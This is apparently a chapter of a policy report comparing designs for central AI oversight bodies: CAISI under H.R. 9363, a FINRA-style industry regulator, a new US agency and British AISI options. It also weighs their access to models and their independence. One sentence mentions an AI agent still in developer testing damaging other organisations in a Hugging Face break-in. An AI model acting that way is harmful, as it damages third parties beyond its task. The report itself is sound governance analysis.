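Several proposals go further than a shared pool and put much of a government's AI expertise in one body, sometimes with the power to keep a model off the market. The mildest would give CAISI a legal basis and more money. Others would create an industry-run regulator under government supervision, or a new government agency. Four questions help to judge whether such a body could spot a systemic risk and get somebody to deal with it:

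- Can it examine a model if the developer objects?
- Can it find out who uses the model in every sector?
- Must it report systemic risks to people who can act on them?
- Can it withstand pressure from politicians and from the industry?

### Writing CAISI into law

Congress has never authorised CAISI, so an administration could close it without a vote. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a graduate degree in AI, argued in January 2026 that the centre needed a long-term mission and that it was unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on 18 June, and the House Science Committee advanced it unanimously a week later, as AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records.

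H.R. 9363 would keep the centre inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a 22 June draft that the committee then amended further, leaves testing voluntary, so a developer could still refuse to hand over a model. It also gives the centre no power to make or enforce rules.

The centre also could not require banks or hospitals to disclose which models they use. Its director would have to consult the Energy Department, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but would choose which other agencies to consult. The draft names no regulator of finance or medicines, so the director would decide whether to consult them.

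One clause could make it harder for the centre to help such regulators. No federal, state or local government could regulate a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the centre, and the centre could not publish that information without the developer's consent. If a developer told the centre that its model drops the last paragraph of long documents, the Federal Trade Commission could not use this against the developer. A bank supervisor could probably still ask a bank how it copes with the flaw, because the bank did not supply the information, but someone would first have to tell the supervisor about it. It is less clear whether the clause covers flaws the centre finds in its own tests.

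The clause fits poorly with Obernolte's description of CAISI's evaluations as essential for "creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". Regulators could use the centre's test methods more easily than its evidence. The argument for the clause is that developers who can refuse to cooperate will share less if what they disclose could get them fined. A legal right to test models would make the clause much less necessary.

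The centre would report to Congress every year on its budget, its staffing gaps, foreign competition and new AI capabilities that affect security. The draft does not require it to report on how many sectors depend on the same model, though one more line could add this.

The bill would give the centre's director a place in any AI policy process that the White House convenes, and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISI had neither when officials restricted Anthropic's models in June. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The draft also permits, but does not require, the director to publish evaluations, so officials could halt publication again. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

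A law that places CAISI in one department may not settle who runs it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to CNA. About six months later, the White House planned to take three of the centre's senior staff. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

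### How much money, and in which department?

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI gets now but less than the $26 million that IFP estimates for a reduced version of CAISI's work. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The centre could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.

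Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stopped the committee from going above $20 million.

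The larger figure comes from the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, and would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department.

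Under the draft, CAISI would license private auditors, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. Cybersecurity Dive says the auditors would check whether developers met the draft's transparency rules, which include publishing assessments of their models' risks. Developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. Private firms would then hold much of the expertise, and CAISI would need enough of its own to judge the auditors.

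Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business may conflict with safety. But a move to a security department would probably take the testers further from the regulators of banks and hospitals. H.R. 9363 allows but does not require the secretary to study a move, and only one within the Commerce Department.

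None of this is law. Obernolte and Trahan broke their draft into smaller bills, and 11 of them had cleared the Science Committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). Obernolte hoped for a combined vote in December. The draft's safety rules and its most disputed provision, a limit on state laws about how companies build AI models, went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

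The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would require more incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

### Preparing for an AI emergency

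The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed a wider role for CAISI in November 2025, before the disputes over Mythos and Fable. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, the think tank's report on managing AI risks, Egan, Michaels and Withers urge the government to notice new risks sooner, change its policies faster and respond better when something goes wrong. AI changes faster than governments normally make policy, they argue, so officials who wait for full evidence may act too late, while those who act early must rely on forecasts.

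One proposal for noticing risks would make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks across the government, with enough money for the job. Congress would protect employees of AI companies who report dangers. The White House science office and CAISI would prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary agreements failed.

To speed up policymaking, a working group under the science office and the National Security Council would coordinate agencies, plan for emergencies and report regularly to Congress. An emergency plan might have helped in June 2026 by setting out who should test a reported way around a model's safeguards, and how long the developer had to respond, before anyone considered withdrawing the model.

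Egan and colleagues propose that AI companies help CISA update its instructions for handling incidents, and that agencies practise their responses with companies and non-profits. They also want a formal review after each serious incident. This may be their most useful idea for systemic risk, because reviewers could compare records from every affected sector and find where the incident began.

The plan's weakness is its focus on national security. If a model made the same lending mistake at fifty banks, the working group might never hear of it. Two White House offices would also lead the group, so it would have little protection from political pressure. Egan and colleagues chose limited measures because they think heavy regulation could damage American AI. But an accident could also damage it, and they point out that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. A government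 could adopt most of their proposals without creating a new agency, and could add bank and hospital regulators to the exercises at little cost.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The industry funds it and the SEC supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the dangers grew.

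Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* had proposed something similar in June. In July the administration was considering its own plan for an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Hassabis hoped the new body would be running by the end of the year, but in December it was still only an idea.

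The new body would employ the experts itself. Hassabis wants the industry to provide most of the money so that the body can afford leading specialists and enough computing power. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the most detailed design so far, estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that price, CAISI's whole budget would pay for ten people, with nothing left for computers. Thomas would raise the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no AI developer could threaten to stop paying. Permanent staff would run the tests and audits, and engineers on loan from the developers would help draft the rules.

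How much the government would see depends on the agency that supervises the body. Thomas would build this agency from CAISI's testing staff, separate it from NIST and keep it in the Commerce Department. It would approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals and punish serious violations itself. If the body failed to write a rule the agency requested, the agency could write its own.

The supervisors would need to understand the tests well enough to challenge them. But a private body that paid salaries of $1 million could easily hire away government testers, who earn a fraction of that. CAISI might then have the legal right to examine all the results but too few people to judge them. Hassabis proposes that federal agencies and the national laboratories take part in national security tests, which would keep some expertise in government. Neither Hassabis nor Thomas proposes giving the regulators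 of banks, hospitals or power companies a right to the results.

The body would know a lot about models but little about who uses them, except perhaps in the case of open-weight models. Thomas wants American companies to run open-weight models only from an approved list, and to declare that they have not weakened the safeguards. If the supervising agency kept these declarations, it could count how many hospitals and banks ran the same open-weight model, which would help fill a gap in supervisors' lists of suppliers.

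### Who would control the industry's regulator?

Many critics fear that the developers would end up regulating themselves. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, uses the history of finance to argue that self-regulation can be only part of AI regulation. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed and works under a public agency, the SEC, but there is no comparable set of laws for AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under the SEC's supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite both objections. They also describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately showed to lawmakers, under which developers would have paid the evaluators who checked their models. Anthropic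 has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

Thomas replies that good design can limit the industry's influence. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and nobody could join the board without majority support from both groups. Developers also have some reason to want strict enforcement, because a rule that is cheap for one company may be expensive for its rivals.

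Thomas also argues that a private board would be better protected from the White House than a government agency. Since the recent court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Only the board could remove its own members, and their terms would last longer than a president's.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that the board could keep this independence. Congress cannot legally give a private body the power to coerce companies unless public officials keep the final say. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An order to keep an AI model off the market could cost a developer billions of dollars, so it would probably need government approval as well. The board would therefore be least independent when making such orders, which are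 the decisions a president would most want to influence.

Cato would prefer several smaller bodies, each under an existing agency. CISA might supervise one for cyberattacks and the health department one for biological risks, while CAISI set minimum standards and kept all the agencies informed about new developments. This would put each test near people who know the subject. It would also recreate gaps, since a model that leaves allergies out of patients' notes poses neither a cyber nor a biological risk. Cato wants CAISI to link the bodies, but does not ask it to find out which sectors share a model.

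Hassabis's proposal has another gap, because it covers only models that a company is about to release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* collects responses to the essay, including a question from Eli Tyre about a company that keeps a powerful model for its own use. Thomas's version would cover such models. Internal use matters for systemic risk too, since an agent that a developer is still testing can damage other organisations, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

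### The case for a new American agency

The legal scholar Ryan Calo made an early case for a central agency in a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. Different agencies were dealing with drones, driverless cars and surgical robots, although these machines raised many of the same questions. Calo's commission would at first have advised other agencies, courts and lawmakers without making rules of its own, which made it closer to a shared group of experts than to a regulator. It would have had no right to inspect a company's product.

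Recent proposals are much stronger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants an agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Congress could also give this power to an existing agency. The American AI Security Act, which two congressmen introduced in November 2026, would require developers to let the NSA examine their most powerful models for 30 days before release, or 60 if it needed more time. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The bill would give the government access to the models, but the NSA would check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological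 or radiological weapons, so it would not learn whether hospitals and banks depended on the same model.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency with a wider task. They compare American technology law to software that programmers have patched for decades but never rebuilt. In 1988, for example, Congress passed a video rental privacy law after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history, but it never passed a general privacy law. Each narrow law left gaps that later ones had to work around. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result "regulatory debt" and think rules for a few frontier developers would add to it.

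Their agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They want it to reach beyond AI developers because AI depends on other markets, including cloud computing, search engines and app stores. This breadth is the agency's main advantage for finding shared dependencies. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on the same morning in September 2026, an agency with power over both AI and cloud companies could have asked whose machines each service ran on. A body that supervised only the developers might have needed outside help to check their answers.

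Thomas objects that a new agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. It would also struggle to hire, because Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million. One reply, drawing on Ramzanali and Lenhart's argument, is that quick fixes have drawbacks too. The government restricted and then released two companies' models within a few weeks, through private negotiations, and left no rules for the next case. A new agency could also start with CAISI's staff and some of its test methods.

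A president could dismiss a new agency's leaders, so the agency would have less protection from the White House than its supporters might hope. Congress could still require it to publish its test results and explain its decisions, which would at least make interference easier to see.

Responsibility for AI is also divided in Congress. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it might take over part of their work. The same leaders would have to agree on which committee would oversee a new agency.

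### A British regulator or an independent AISI?

British proposals differ on whether the main testing body should have legal powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single AI regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 joint paper argued that AISI should become independent of its ministry by law but should not regulate, because developers would trust it less if it did. It accepted that Britain might eventually need a separate regulator for frontier AI, but its contributors disagreed about whether to create one soon or wait until the science of testing had matured.

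Their version of AISI would have a mandate to share relevant information with sector regulators and the public, while respecting trade secrets. H.R. 9363, by contrast, restricts what other agencies may do with a developer's information. If AISI found that a model dropped the last paragraph of long documents, it could tell the health regulator, which could use the finding to hold the developer to its safety promises. AISI would also share staff and equipment, map risks and watch for new ones, much as the Turing Institute's hub would have done.

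The paper cites an earlier British body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, as a warning. It was supposed to become independent but never did, and it was less effective as a result. AISI has not gained legal independence either. A dedicated regulator would have a legal right to examine models, but developers might give it less informal help. The first years of the EU's AI Office should give some evidence on whether developers are less open with a tester that can fine them.

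Funding matters as much as legal status. When the joint paper appeared, the government had set aside £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million for AI skills at existing regulators. A government that put nearly all its funding for AI expertise into the central body could end up with excellent test results that few regulators were able to use.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the British government in January 2025, proposed a central body for nearly the opposite purpose. Clifford worried that sector regulators might not do enough to encourage AI. In that case, he wanted the government to consider a body with a "higher risk tolerance", according to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*. The body could license trials of AI products even if a sector regulator's rules would forbid them.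 The government endorsed all 50 of Clifford's recommendations.

Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that a regulator that put people's rights ahead of innovation might be overruled. Clifford's plan includes two safeguards: the body would accept liability for the risks of the products it licensed, and the government could first try the idea on a small scale. Liability would give the body a reason to be careful, though taxpayers would probably pay for its mistakes. Its staff would also see products from many sectors, so they might notice that several applicants relied on the same model. But they would see only new products whose makers wanted an exemption, and a body that exists to speed up approvals has little reason to look for shared weaknesses.

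### Model access without customer lists

| Design | Access to models | Data across sectors | Duty to report systemic risk | Protection from pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | Voluntary | Cannot demand it | Yearly report, mainly on security and competition | Direct line to White House councils, but the director can be dismissed |
| FINRA-style body | Voluntary, then a condition of release | Mostly about developers | None proposed | Board outside the president's control, but industry money |
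| New US agency | Required by law | Potentially wide | Congress would have to add one | President can dismiss its leaders |
| Independent AISI | Depends on developers' legal duties | Relies on other regulators | Mandate to share findings | Independent by law |
| Clifford's central body | Through applications for trials | Applicants only | None proposed | Purpose favours innovation |

The stronger designs do much more to provide access to models than to reveal who uses them. Yet a body with legal power over developers could get much of this information from them, because developers know who their business customers are. It could ask the five largest suppliers in the Cambridge survey how many banks, hospitals and power companies bought each model, which would take far less work than questioning every bank and hospital.

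Developers' answers would be incomplete. If a hospital's software reaches the model through a cloud provider, the developer may see only the cloud provider and not the hospital. The developer also cannot say whether the hospital could manage without the model for two days. The central body would still need health inspectors to find that out, but it could tell them which model to ask about.
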